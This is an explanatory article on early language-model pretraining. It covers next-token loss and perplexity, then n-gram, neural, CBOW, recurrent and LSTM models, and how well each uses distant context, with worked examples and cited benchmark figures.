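# How attention and human feedback addressed the limits of early language-model pretraining

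## Next-word prediction and three ways context can be lost

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every word that could come next in a text. *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", after which "blue" and "clear" should get high probabilities and "refrigerator" a very low one. Developers build the large models behind today's chatbots in stages. The first and largest stage, pretraining, repeats this kind of prediction over an enormous body of text and produces a base model. Later stages train the base model to follow instructions and give replies that people prefer.

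Good next-word prediction depends on context, the preceding text. Early language models used it poorly. They worked from a short stretch of text, many weighted its words crudely, and their training treated all mistakes as equally serious. Two later techniques get most of the credit for the improvement since then: attention, which combines earlier words according to their content, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its replies. The first GPT model, in 2018, already combined attention with next-word prediction, and human feedback does not change how much text a model can use. Popular accounts often conflate the two techniques and wrongly suggest that attention replaced next-word prediction and that human feedback lengthened the usable text.

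### Tokens, probabilities and perplexity

Strictly speaking, models predict tokens rather than words. A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens from a fixed list. A common word is usually one token, while a rare surname may take three or four. OpenAI's *gpt oss* models use a list of 201,088 tokens, according to their model card. A model can still process a word that never occurred in training, because smaller tokens can always spell it out. The examples below treat each word as one token to keep the arithmetic short.

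Predictions of single tokens are enough to give the probability of a whole text. The link is the chain rule of probability:

$$P(w_1, \ldots, w_n) = P(w_1)\,P(w_2 \mid w_1)\,P(w_3 \mid w_1, w_2)\cdots P(w_n \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{n-1})$$

The vertical bar means "given". The equation is exact, but a model that drops part of the history only approximates it. The earliest models had to drop nearly all of the history because they estimated probabilities by counting, and most long histories never occur twice, even on the entire web.

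Jurafsky and Martin work through the sentence "I want English food" with a model that predicts each word from the single word before it. The model uses counts from 9,332 sentences that people addressed to a restaurant-information system in Berkeley. It also predicts the end of the sentence, which counts as one more token.

| Token to predict | What comes before it | Probability | Loss (minus the natural log) |
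|---|---|---|---|
| I | start of sentence | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| want | I | 0.33 | 1.11 |
| English | want | 0.0011 | 6.81 |
| food | English | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| end of sentence | food | 0.68 | 0.39 |

Multiplying the five probabilities gives 0.000031. For a long text, the product becomes too small for a computer to store, so practitioners add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. The sum, here −10.39, is the log-likelihood of the sentence. Reversing its sign gives the loss, which training is designed to reduce. The loss here is 10.39 in total, or 2.08 per token.

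Perplexity is the exponential of that average loss. Here it is about 8, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words at each step. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with a toy language of three colour words. A model that gives each colour a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3 on any text, while one that gives "red" a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89 on the text "red red red red blue". Lower perplexity is better, but the comparison is valid only between models that share a vocabulary.

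Perplexity dates from speech-recognition research in the 1970s and is still used at the frontier. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed it as a common yardstick for AI developers and published the company's own results on a fixed set of its internal code. The results are in log-perplexity, the average loss before exponentiation. *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (Aubard, 2026) reports values of roughly 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model without a public name. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line to the data and found a fall of about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and 0.156 a year after that. Lower perplexity usually goes with better performance on practical tasks but does not guarantee it, partly because of how the average treats individual tokens.

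### The objective in the first GPT paper

The paper that introduced the first GPT, by Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, gives the pretraining objective in one line:

$$L_1(\mathcal{U}) = \sum_i \log P(u_i \mid u_{i-k}, \ldots, u_{i-1}; \Theta)$$

The training text $\mathcal{U}$, here more than 7,000 unpublished books, is a sequence of tokens $u_1, \ldots, u_n$. The model predicts each token $u_i$ from the $k$ tokens before it, $u_{i-k}, \ldots, u_{i-1}$, and $P$ is the probability it gives to the token the author wrote. The sum runs over the positions in the text. Training adjusts the model's parameters, $\Theta$, to make this sum as large as possible, which is the same as making the loss as small as possible.

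The most important symbol here is $k$, the size of the context window. The formula conditions each token on only the last $k$ tokens, rather than on everything before it as the chain rule does. With $k = 1$, it describes the restaurant model. Radford and colleagues trained on sequences of 512 tokens, and OpenAI extended the window of its gpt-oss models to 131,072. But $k$ is a maximum, and most training predictions use fewer tokens. In a sequence of 512 tokens, the second token has one predecessor and the last has 511, so the average prediction uses about 256 tokens of context.

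The formula was not new in 2018 (the paper calls the objective "standard"), and it has changed little since. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026), a paper on training models to predict several tokens ahead, gives the ordinary next-token loss as the same sum with the sign reversed. It adds that programmers usually divide the sum by the number of predicted tokens. This turns the sum into an average without changing the tokens' relative weights.

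Radford and colleagues call this stage unsupervised because it needs no labels. Their second stage used labelled datasets, in which each example came with an answer, such as whether one sentence follows from another. In pretraining, the text supplies the answers. *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025) describes the target sequence as a "shifted-by-one" copy of the input. For example, if the input is "I want English", the targets are "want English food". Because every prediction has a right answer and training penalises departures from it, "unsupervised" is a little misleading, and many researchers now prefer "self-supervised".

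### Window, weighting and loss

Suppose page 1 of a novel introduces a lighthouse keeper named Marguerite, and for the next 39 pages the narrator calls her only "the keeper". On page 40 she signs a letter, and the next word is her name. At roughly 400 tokens a page, nearly 16,000 tokens separate the two appearances of her name. A model can fail to predict "Marguerite" for any of three reasons, which people often treat as one when they discuss "context".

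The name may lie outside the window. With $k = 512$, the model's prediction on page 40 depends on only a little over one page of text. If two versions of the novel differed only in the keeper's name on page 1, the model would give exactly the same probabilities for the signature in both, and further training could not change that. The model could recover the name only if the novel was in its training data, since the name may then have left a trace in the parameters. A window of 131,072 tokens holds the first forty pages several times over, so it includes the name.

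But a name inside the window can still have almost no influence on the prediction. The model has to reduce about 16,000 tokens to one set of probabilities, and its architecture determines how. If it simply averaged its context, "Marguerite" would have a weight of about 1/16,000, the same as a comma. *Theoretical Analysis of Muon on Transformers for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) describes a simplified model in which this step is easy to follow. The model computes a weight for each token in the context and uses the weights to average the vectors that represent those tokens. It then converts the average into probabilities for the next token. The weights affect the loss only through these probabilities. When the context is a single token, its weight is 1 whatever the parameters are.

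The third possible reason is that training rewards the model very little for getting the name right. If a model learns to raise the probability of "Marguerite" on page 40 from 0.01 to 0.9, the loss on that token falls by 4.5, which is a lot. But averaged over the 16,000 tokens of the forty pages, this lowers the loss by about 0.0003 and the perplexity by about 0.03 percent, the same as an equal improvement on a comma would.

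The loss weights every token equally, but tokens the model considers improbable add more to it. In the restaurant sentence, "English" alone accounted for about two thirds of the loss because the model had given it such a low probability. The loss does not measure how much a token matters or how bad the alternatives were. In *Lecture 7* of a Stanford course on language processing, Yang gives the example of a model completing "Avatar is a ... TV show", where the reference text has "fantasy". "Adventure" would be a forgivable substitute and "musical" a plain error, but the loss depends only on the probability of "fantasy", so it is the same whichever wrong word received the rest. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) makes the same criticism of training on human-written summaries, where the objective does not distinguish making up a fact from choosing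 a different synonym. *Towards Generalization of Block Attention via Automatic Segmentation and Block Distillation* (2026), which aims to make attention more efficient, also replaces the equal weights with unequal ones because the ordinary loss "contains no information on the different degrees of importance for each token".

Measurements on whole books show how little the average loss falls when a model sees more context. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested three long-context models on six novel-length books, varying the maximum number of preceding tokens the models could use to predict each token. For the model Yi, the average loss fell from 2.105 with about 2,000 tokens of context to 2.015 with about 64,000. (The paper's table labels these figures perplexity, but its formula omits the exponential; the true perplexities are about 8.2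 and 7.5.) So a window 32 times as long reduced the loss by about 4 percent. Nouns and adjectives gained the most, and the first token of a word tended to gain more than the rest, as one would expect if distant text helps with things like names. But when the context doubled from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens, Yi's predictions improved for 39.8 percent of tokens and got worse for 35.4 percent. The models also became more confident with longer contexts, on wrong predictions as well as right ones, and Hu and colleagues suspect that this accounts for part of the falling loss. With only six books and three models, the exact figures deserve some caution, but they suggest that a model can have a respectable average loss and still fail to predict many names like Marguerite.

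Two of the three limits are visible in the GPT formula. The window is there as $k$. The equal treatment of tokens is there too, and it becomes obvious if one writes in the weights that the formula leaves implicit:

$$\sum_i w_i \log P(u_i \mid u_{i-k}, \ldots, u_{i-1}; \Theta), \qquad w_i = 1 \text{ for every } i$$

The weights $w_i$ apply to the tokens being predicted. The formula has no such weights for the context tokens, which appear to the right of the bar. $P$ takes all of them together, and how it uses them depends on the choice of network. Radford and colleagues' main model was a Transformer, an architecture built around attention. For comparison, they trained an LSTM, an older design that processes tokens one after another, in the same framework. Its average score on a set of language tasks was 5.6 points lower. Both networks had the same objective, so the objective cannot account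 for the difference.

The objective can affect weighting, because training adjusts all of $\Theta$ to improve prediction, including any parameters that produce the weights on context tokens. A model that learns to find the keeper's name does so because this improves its predictions. The training signal for this is weak where distant words seldom matter, and an architecture that can only average has no parameters for adjusting the weights.

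Attention lets the network inside $P$ compute from the content of the text how much weight to give each token in the window. Human feedback supplements the next-word loss with a training stage that scores whole replies by what people prefer, so an invented fact can lower the score more than an unexpected synonym does.

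## Short windows and averaged words, up to 2013

Developers can raise the window size $k$ in the GPT formula if they have the computing power, but in the counting models that came before neural networks, $k$ was rarely more than four.

### Counting short sequences

An n-gram is a sequence of $n$ words. An n-gram model predicts each word from the $n-1$ words before it and ignores any earlier words. The restaurant model was a bigram model ($n = 2$), which uses one preceding word. Trigram models ($n = 3$) use two. Most commercial speech recognisers still relied on trigram models when *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling* (Goodman, 2001) compared the available improvements.

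The probabilities come from counts, $C$, in a training text:

$$P(w_i \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1}) \approx \frac{C(w_{i-n+1} \ldots w_{i-1}\, w_i)}{C(w_{i-n+1} \ldots w_{i-1})}$$

Goodman's example is "party on Tuesday". If "party on" occurs 20 times in the training text but "Tuesday" never follows it, the estimated probability of "Tuesday" after "party on" is 0/20. A speech recogniser using this model could never output the phrase, however clearly the speaker pronounced it, and one such zero in a test text makes the perplexity infinite.

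Smoothing techniques move some probability from sequences that occurred to sequences that did not. The simplest adds one to every count. Chen and Goodman, in *An Empirical Study of Smoothing Techniques for Language Modeling*, point out that this gives "burnish the" and "burnish thou" the same probability if neither occurs in the training text, although "the" is much more common than "thou". Mixing estimates from longer and shorter contexts works better. Suppose "Tuesday" never follows "party on" in the training text, but makes up 1 percent of the words after "on" and 0.05 percent of all words. If the trigram, bigram and single-word estimates have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the probability of "Tuesday" after "party on" is 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.0005, or about 0.003. The best method in Goodman's tests, Kneser-Ney smoothing, also uses the number of different words that each word follows.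 "Francisco" is common but nearly always comes after "San", so it gets a low probability after "on".

Smoothing prevents zeros, but only by falling back on even less context. Longer n-grams make the shortage of data worse. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{12}$ possible trigrams and $10^{20}$ possible 5-grams. A training text of 5 trillion words contains at most 5 trillion different 5-grams, or one in every 20 million possible. Most of the missing sequences are gibberish, but many are ordinary phrases that nobody happened to write. Storage is also a problem. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) puts the size of the 5-gram table for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens at 28 terabytes.

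Goodman tested $n$-grams of up to 20 words on 284 million words of business news. Moving from 4-grams to 5-grams lowered perplexity by about 4 percent. Moving to 6-grams lowered it by a little over 1 percent more, and moving to 7-grams by less than 1 percent. Longer $n$-grams gave no further improvement. With only 100,000 words of training text, the improvement stopped at trigrams.

Liu and colleagues later removed the limit on $n$. Instead of using a table, their program searches a sorted index of the corpus for the longest run of recent tokens that occurs there, then counts what came next. On human-written text, this method assigned the correct next token a probability above one half 47 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for n-grams with a small $n$. So short windows had been discarding useful information. But the method needs an exact match, which limited how much context it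 could use. Even with 360 billion tokens of training text, the median match was only six tokens long.

Accounts differ on how much context counting models used in practice. Liu and colleagues give $n = 5$ as the most common choice, while O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, put the maximum in production systems at 10 to 20 tokens. Both windows are far too short to recover the name "Marguerite" in the lighthouse novel.

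### Caches and skips

Some researchers tried to reach further back without longer n-grams. A cache model counts the words in the document so far and mixes the result with the ordinary n-gram prediction, so a name becomes more probable once it has appeared. A cache covering all forty pages of the novel would include "Marguerite", but only as one word among thousands. Goodman also tried a cache of trigrams, which uses the two preceding words. It improved predictions almost twice as much as a cache of single words did.

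Skipping models, or skip-grams, leave gaps in the context. Suppose the training text contains "show Stan a good time" but never "show John a good time". An ordinary 5-gram model has no count for the second phrase and falls back on "John a good" and then "a good". A skipping model can ignore the name, match "show ___ a good" and predict "time".

Both methods had practical drawbacks. If a speech recogniser misheard a word, the cache made the same mistake more likely the next time, unless the user corrected every error. Skipping added little to a good 5-gram model and made it larger and slower to search. Goodman then combined these methods with 5-grams, Kneser-Ney smoothing, word classes and separate models for different types of sentence. On the largest training set, the combined model had 41 percent lower perplexity than a plain trigram model. A version without the cache cut a speech recogniser's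 word errors by only 8.9 percent, and Goodman estimated that the full model was very roughly 32 times the size of a standard trigram. He concluded that trigrams remained the standard because "no improvements justify the cost".

### Word vectors in a fixed window

A counting model learns nothing about one word from examples of another unless developers add word classes. *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues, 2003) gives the example of a training text that contains "The cat is walking in the bedroom". This sentence should make "A dog was running in a room" more likely, but the two sentences share only the word "in".

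Bengio and colleagues replaced the table of counts with a neural network that represents each word by a vector, a list of 30 to 100 numbers. Training adjusts these numbers along with the rest of the network, and words with similar uses tend to acquire similar vectors. Because similar vectors produce similar outputs, training on a sentence about a cat also raises the probability of many sentences about dogs.

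To predict a word, the network looks up the vectors of the previous $n-1$ words, places them end to end in order and multiplies the result by a matrix of learned weights. This is equivalent to giving each position its own matrix and adding up the products, which is how *Scalable Machine Translation in Memory Constrained Environments* (2016) writes its version of the model. With Bengio and colleagues' choice of function, the step is:

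$$h = \tanh(d + H_1 x_1 + H_2 x_2 + \cdots + H_{n-1} x_{n-1})$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector of the word $j$ places back, $H_j$ is the matrix for that position and $d$ is a vector of constants. The tanh function maps each number to a value between −1 and 1. A final layer turns $h$ into a score for every word in the vocabulary. The softmax function then takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, so that the results are positive and add up to 1.

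Each extra word of context adds a fixed number of parameters to Bengio and colleagues' network but multiplies the number of possible n-grams by the size of the vocabulary. Their largest network had a vocabulary of 17,964 words and used five words of context. By their formula, it had about 11.9 million parameters. The same vocabulary allows more than $10^{25}$ different 6-grams.

On the Brown corpus, a collection of about 1.2 million words from varied English texts, their best system reached a perplexity of 252, against 312 for the best n-gram model, a reduction of 19 percent. (The paper reports 24 percent because it divides the same gap by 252.) This system averaged the network's predictions with those of a trigram model; the best network alone scored 268. On a larger collection of news text, the combined system scored 109 against 117 for the best n-gram model, after three weeks of training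 on 40 processors. The network also benefited more from additional context. One version improved from 293 to 279 when its window grew from two words to four, while the best n-gram score stayed at 312.

These comparisons may overstate the network's advantage somewhat. Goodman had already tested an earlier version, from 2000, against the strongest n-gram model he could build from the same few preceding words. The n-gram model scored 254.6 and the network 258, practically a tie. He still considered the network's results very good, because its developers had combined it with a weak trigram model and could easily have chosen a better one.

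The network's matrices are fixed after training, so the same $H_3$ multiplies the vector of the third word back whether that word is "Marguerite" or "the". The two words still affect the prediction differently, because their vectors differ and tanh lets the words in the window interact to some extent. But the network has no step that uses the words in the window to compute how much weight each position should get.

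### Averaging the context

Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, dropped even the weights for positions. Their continuous bag-of-words model, or CBOW, averages the vectors of the surrounding words to predict the missing word. It worked best with four words on each side. Because it needs the words that come after the gap, it cannot write a text from left to right. It was designed to learn good word vectors for other programs to use. With such vectors, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" famously gives a result close to "queen".

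Mikolov and colleagues averaged the word vectors to speed up training. With eight context words and vectors of 640 numbers, their formulas for computational complexity imply about 3.3 million parameter accesses per training example for a network of Bengio's type and about 16,000 for CBOW. CBOW also scored higher on a test of word relationships, with 24 percent on questions of meaning and 64 percent on questions of grammar, compared with 23 and 53 percent for the larger network.

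An average of word vectors doesn't preserve the order of the words in a sentence, though. Suppose CBOW has to fill the gap in the headline "dog bites man, ___ called" with either "doctor" or "vet". The vectors below are made up and have two components each.

| Context word | Vector |
|---|---|
| dog | (2, 0) |
| bites | (1, 1) |
| man | (0, 3) |
| called | (1, 0) |

The average is (1, 1). CBOW has a separate set of vectors for the words it predicts, so let "doctor" be (1, 2) and "vet" be (2, 0). To score a candidate, the model multiplies each component of the candidate's vector by the matching component of the average and adds the products. This gives 3 for "doctor" and 2 for "vet", which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. The headline "man bites dog, ___ called" contains the same four context words, so the average is the same and "doctor" again gets 0.73, though "vet" now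 seems the better guess.

Weighting words by position can distinguish these headlines. If the word just before the gap has a weight of 1 and the others 0, "doctor" is almost certain after "man" in the first headline, and "vet" has a probability of 0.88 after "dog" in the second. But in "man bites dog again, ___ called", the weight of 1 goes to "again" instead of "dog". A full network with a separate matrix for each position is more flexible, but the matrix applied to a word still depends on the word's position, not on the word itself.

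In real text, a reversal of this kind harms prediction surprisingly little, because who did what to whom seldom determines the next word, even though it matters a great deal to the meaning. O'Connor and Andreas trained Transformers on Wikipedia text in which they had scrambled the earlier 512 tokens of context. Shuffling all the words in that passage removed 41 percent of its benefit for predicting the next 256 tokens and 84 percent for the 256 after those. Shuffling words only within groups of three, which can turn "man bites dog" into "dog bites man", removed 14 and 41 percent respectively.

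### Which early models weighted all words alike

CBOW gives every context word the same weight, so with eight context words, each has a weight of one eighth. Sonkar, Waters and Baraniuk (2020), in *Attention Word Embedding*, call this a limitation because some words have more predictive value than others. Training can still reduce an uninformative word's influence by giving it a vector that barely changes the scores. But the model cannot adjust a word's contribution for its distance from the word being predicted. Ling, Lin and colleagues (2015) observe in *Not All Contexts Are Created Equal* that "the" is a good clue that a noun such as "game" comes next but a poor clue to words further away.

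Ling and colleagues built a version of CBOW that learns a weight for each combination of word and position. Setting all the added parameters to zero makes the weights equal and restores the original model. The learned weights improved the vectors for grammatical tasks. A score for grouping words by part of speech without labeled examples rose from 50.4 to 54.0, but accuracy in judging whether film reviews were positive fell from 72.0 to 71.4 percent.

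N-gram models take word order into account by keeping a separate count for every ordered sequence, so "party on" and "on party" have different counts. When a sequence is missing, the model usually drops the most distant word first, and Goodman's experiments confirmed that the nearest word is by far the most important. Bengio and colleagues' network also distinguishes between positions, with a matrix for each. CBOW's sister model, the continuous skip-gram, predicts the surrounding words from the middle one and, despite its name, is not a skipping n-gram. Unlike CBOW, it gives nearby words more weight. In Mikolov and colleagues' experiments, it trained on every adjacent word but on only about one in ten of the words ten places away.

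N-grams and Bengio and colleagues' network both ignored everything outside the window. Recurrent networks, already in use by 2013, had no fixed boundary. Another possible remedy is to keep the window and add an average of the text before it. Sun and Iyyer tried this with modern hardware in *Revisiting Simple Neural Probabilistic Language Models* (2021). On a standard set of Wikipedia articles, Bengio and colleagues' original design had a perplexity of 216, and a much deeper version with a longer window reached 41.9. Adding a plain average of the earlier tokens lowered this to 37.7, and an average with learned weights lowered it to 31.7. A Transformer of the same size reached 25.0. When both had fewer than twenty tokens of context, the updated network outperformed the Transformer.

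Sun and Iyyer also tested the models on passages whose final word can be predicted only from distant text. The updated network, which included the learned average, got 0.4 percent of these words right, while the Transformer got 30.6 percent. On a control set where the final word did not have to depend on distant text, they scored 30.5 and 35.8 percent. Averaging the earlier text had lowered the perplexity considerably, but the average was almost useless for recovering a particular word from that text.

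## Recurrent networks and the loss of distant words, 2010 to 2018

A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and carries a single vector, its state, from each word to the next. Mikolov, Karafiát and colleagues (2010), in *Recurrent neural network based language model*, used a simple network of this kind for speech recognition. Its central step is:

$$h_t = f(W h_{t-1} + U x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the vector for the current word, $h_{t-1}$ is the state after the previous word, and $W$ and $U$ are matrices of learned weights that stay the same at every step. The function $f$, a sigmoid, maps each number to a value between 0 and 1. A softmax layer then turns the new state $h_t$ into probabilities for the next word.

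The formula has no window size $k$. Each state depends on the one before it, back to the first word, so a different name for the lighthouse keeper on page 1 could change the prediction on page 40, which is impossible with a window of 512 tokens. Mikolov and colleagues trained recurrent networks on 6.4 million words of newspaper text, and their best single network had a perplexity of 171, against 221 for a 5-gram model with Kneser-Ney smoothing. But adding a cache of recent words still improved the predictions, and they concluded that simple recurrent networks probably did not capture "truly long context information".

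### Why distant words fade

Training adjusts the weights according to the gradient, which gives the change in the loss for a small change in each weight. To learn that a word is worth keeping, the network needs the part of the gradient that connects a late prediction error to a much earlier state. That connection runs through every state in between. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, write it as a product:

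$$\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_k} = \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}} \cdot \frac{\partial h_{t-1}}{\partial h_{t-2}} \cdots \frac{\partial h_{k+1}}{\partial h_k}$$

Each factor measures how strongly one state depends on the state just before it. The factors are matrices, but single numbers are enough to show the problem. If every factor is 0.9, the product over 50 words is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.005, so only half a percent of the training signal gets through. Over the 16,000 tokens between the two appearances of "Marguerite", it is about $10^{-732}$. This is the vanishing gradient problem. Factors above 1 have the opposite effect. If every factor is 1.1, the product over 50 words is about 117, and updates of that size can ruin training. Pascanu and colleagues dealt with these exploding gradients by clipping, which scales the gradient down whenever it exceeds a threshold but cannot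 restore a signal that has vanished.

With a sigmoid, the factors are usually small because its slope never exceeds 0.25. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, showed that a connection needs a weight above 4 to compensate. Larger weights do not help much, because they push the sigmoid towards its flat ends, where the slope falls faster than the weight grows. Recent words still contribute to the total gradient, so it does not vanish and the network keeps learning, but mostly about those words.

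The same product applies when a trained network processes text. If it is close to zero, a small change in the network's state on page 1 makes almost no difference to its state on page 40.

Pascanu and colleagues demonstrated the training problem with an artificial task. The network read a long series of symbols with an A or a B near the beginning and another in the middle, and at the end it had to report both in order. Standard training failed on sequences of more than 20 symbols, with or without clipping. When the researchers added a term to the loss that penalised shrinking gradients, the same kind of network succeeded every time on sequences of up to 200 symbols. So the network was able to retain the two symbols over sequences of that length, but standard training had failed to find weights that did so.

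Developers made the problem worse by cutting the training text into segments. Following the gradient back through a whole book would have meant storing thousands of states, so standard programs followed it for only 20 or 35 words, according to Chelba, Norouzi and Bengio (2017), in *N-gram Language Modeling using Recurrent Neural Network Estimation*. These programs copied the state into the next segment but stopped the gradient at the boundary. Information from an earlier segment could still affect a prediction, but training could not use errors in that prediction to improve how the network had stored the information. Even so, predictions worsened surprisingly little when Chelba and colleagues cut the segments from 35 words to 4. Perplexity on the Penn Treebank, a collection of *Wall Street Journal* articles, rose from 84 to 88.

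Even a perfectly trained recurrent network would have limited space. Its state is the same size after 16,000 words as after ten, and in the networks that Mikolov and colleagues describe, it usually held between 30 and 500 numbers. These numbers have to store the keeper's name along with the subject of the current sentence, the topic of the chapter and anything else that might help predict later words, and every new word changes them.

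### What the LSTM's gates improved

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's remedy was the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. It adds a second vector, the cell $c_t$, which changes mainly by addition:

$$c_t = f_t\, c_{t-1} + i_t\, z_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \tanh(c_t)$$

The vector $z_t$ is new content that the network computes from the current word and its own previous output. At each step, the network also computes three gates, $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$, which contain numbers between 0 and 1. The input gate $i_t$ controls how much new content enters the cell, and the output gate $o_t$ controls how much of the cell affects the output. The forget gate $f_t$ controls how much old content remains. The 1997 design had no forget gate, which in effect set $f_t$ to 1.

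With $f_t = 1$, the signal along the cell is multiplied by 1 at every step, so it has not shrunk after 50 steps. In principle, an LSTM could open its input gate for "Marguerite", keep it nearly closed for 39 pages and open its output gate when the keeper signs the letter. The forget gate can make the signal shrink again, though usually more slowly. If $f_t$ is always 0.99, 61 percent of the signal remains after 50 words and 13 percent after 200, but only about $10^{-70}$ of it remains after 16,000.

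On artificial tasks, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's LSTM networks learned to connect events more than 1,000 steps apart. The improvement on real text was smaller at first. In 2012, Sundermeyer, Schlüter and Ney found in *LSTM Neural Networks for Language Modeling* that LSTMs had about 8 percent lower perplexity than plain recurrent networks on the Penn Treebank. The LSTMs had more parameters, but enlarging the plain network to a similar size did not close the gap. However, both networks processed each sentence separately, so the gain came from better use of the 20 or so words in a sentence. Joining two sentences lowered the LSTM's perplexity slightly, but joining many raised it.

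A later comparison on Wikipedia articles found a much larger difference. *Frustratingly Short Attention Spans in Neural Language Modeling* (Daniluk, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2017) reported a perplexity of 125.7 for a plain recurrent network and 85.2 for an LSTM with the same number of parameters. By then LSTMs were the standard recurrent language models.

### Words that people guess only from the whole passage

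Lower perplexity does not show that a model uses distant words, so Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (2016) built a test that requires it to. *The LAMBADA dataset* consists of 10,022 passages from unpublished novels, and the task is to guess the last word of each. In one passage, a woman asks a man to take a photograph and explains where the shutter is. In the last sentence, he throws away his cigarette and takes the missing object. The answer is "camera", but many other words would fit that sentence on its own.

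Paperno and colleagues first discarded every passage whose last word was at all likely according to any of four simple language models. They kept a remaining passage only if two people, one after the other, could guess the last word from the whole passage, and then none of up to ten others could guess it in three tries from the final sentence alone. Only about one passage in 25 passed these human stages. Those that passed averaged 75 tokens, and in more than 80 percent of them the missing word had already appeared earlier in the passage. Nearly half of the missing words were names, so many of the passages resemble the lighthouse novel on a much smaller scale.

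For comparison, Paperno and colleagues also tested each model on 5,000 unfiltered passages from the same novels.

| Method | Correct on LAMBADA | Correct on unfiltered passages |
|---|---|---|
| N-gram model | 0.1% | 19.1% |
| N-gram model with cache | 0.1% | 19.1% |
| Plain recurrent network | 0% | 15.4% |
| LSTM | 0% | 21.9% |
| Random capitalised word from the passage | 7.3% | 0% |

None of the standard models exceeded 1 percent accuracy, and picking a capitalised word at random worked better than any of them. These scores exaggerate the models' weakness, because the first filter had removed the passages that similar models could solve. Paperno and colleagues acknowledge that standard models were "bound to fail on it by design". But people could still solve the passages, and GPT models later solved many of them. Length was not the obstacle, because a recurrent network has no fixed context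 window and 75 tokens is short.

### What recurrent models took from their context

Daniluk and colleagues tried to make distant words easier to reach by adding an attention mechanism to an LSTM. The mechanism kept the LSTM's most recent output vectors, computed a weight for each and used the weighted average to help predict the next word. The network could then use information from an earlier position directly, without relying on the state to preserve it. Their best version split each output vector into three parts, using one to compute the weights, one as the content to be averaged and one to predict the next word.

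This version had a perplexity of 75.8 on the Wikipedia articles, well below the ordinary LSTM's 85.2. But the length of the memory made almost no difference. With 1, 5, 10 and 15 past positions available, perplexity was 76.1, 75.8, 76.0 and 75.8. Most of the attention weight fell on the last five positions. Daniluk and colleagues then built a simpler model without attention that just joined parts of the three most recent output vectors. It did about as well, with a perplexity of 75.9.

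The experiment could not show how the model would have used a longer memory, because the memory never held more than 15 positions and training followed the gradient back for only 20 steps. Each LSTM output also summarises the words before it, so a model that puts weight on a recent position can still get some information from older words.

In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) tested LSTMs over much longer contexts. They trained the models in the ordinary way on the Penn Treebank and on a larger set of Wikipedia articles, then altered the context during testing. First they deleted all but the most recent tokens. Perplexity was only 1 percent higher than with the full context when they kept 150 tokens on the Penn Treebank or 250 on Wikipedia, which gives an average effective context of about 200 tokens. During training, the gradient had passed back through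 segments of only about 70 tokens, so the LSTM's state carried some useful information further than the gradient had.

The amount of useful context depended on the word being predicted. For articles such as "the", only about the last 10 tokens mattered. Context beyond 50 tokens did not help predict common words, but more than 200 tokens of context helped predict uncommon ones.

Next, Khandelwal and colleagues shuffled parts of the context. Changing the order of words within a 20-token stretch raised the loss considerably if the stretch was the most recent one, but very little if it was further back. Beyond 50 tokens, they could shuffle or reverse all the remaining words without affecting the loss, but replacing those words with random text raised it. So the LSTM retained some information about which distant words had occurred, roughly the topic, but not their order. At that distance, it treated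 "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" as equivalent, as CBOW did.

A deletion test measured how much the LSTM relied on a word's earlier occurrences to predict it again. For words in the Penn Treebank that had last occurred more than 50 tokens earlier, deleting those occurrences raised perplexity by just 2 percent, whereas deleting all the distant context raised it by 12 percent. The LSTM was apparently predicting such words from the general topic and hardly ever copying them. For words that had occurred within the last 50 tokens, deleting those occurrences raised perplexity by almost 9 percent, whereas deleting the distant context raised it by about 3.5 percent.

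These tests probably overstate how much the models needed the missing information, because the models were never trained on shortened or scrambled text. When Khandelwal and colleagues cut the context to 13 tokens, their model's perplexity rose by 25 percent. Chelba and colleagues instead trained an LSTM on short contexts. With the 12 preceding words, it had a perplexity of 91, only 8 percent above the 84 of an LSTM with unlimited history. A model trained with a dozen words of context can apparently do nearly as well, on average, as one that has the entire text.

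### How little the loss rewards distant words

An LSTM may ignore distant words because it cannot use them or because using them would hardly reduce its loss. The possible reduction is easy to estimate. Suppose that 1 percent of tokens depend on distant text and that using it saves 2 nats on each. (A nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms. Saving 2 nats multiplies the probability of the correct token by about 7.4, for example from 0.1 to 0.74.) The average saving over all tokens is:

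$$0.01 \times 2 + 0.99 \times 0 = 0.02 \text{ nats}$$

Perplexity is multiplied by $e^{-0.02}$, a fall of about 2 percent, so this measure barely distinguishes a model that recovers every such word from one that recovers none. The two assumed figures are only illustrative, and the gain can be larger. In Hu and colleagues' tests, Yi gained 0.09 nats from longer context. But better use of nearby words can easily bring a larger gain. In Daniluk and colleagues' experiment, perplexity fell from 85.2 to 75.8, a gain of 0.12 nats, and a memory of one position was enough for nearly all of it.

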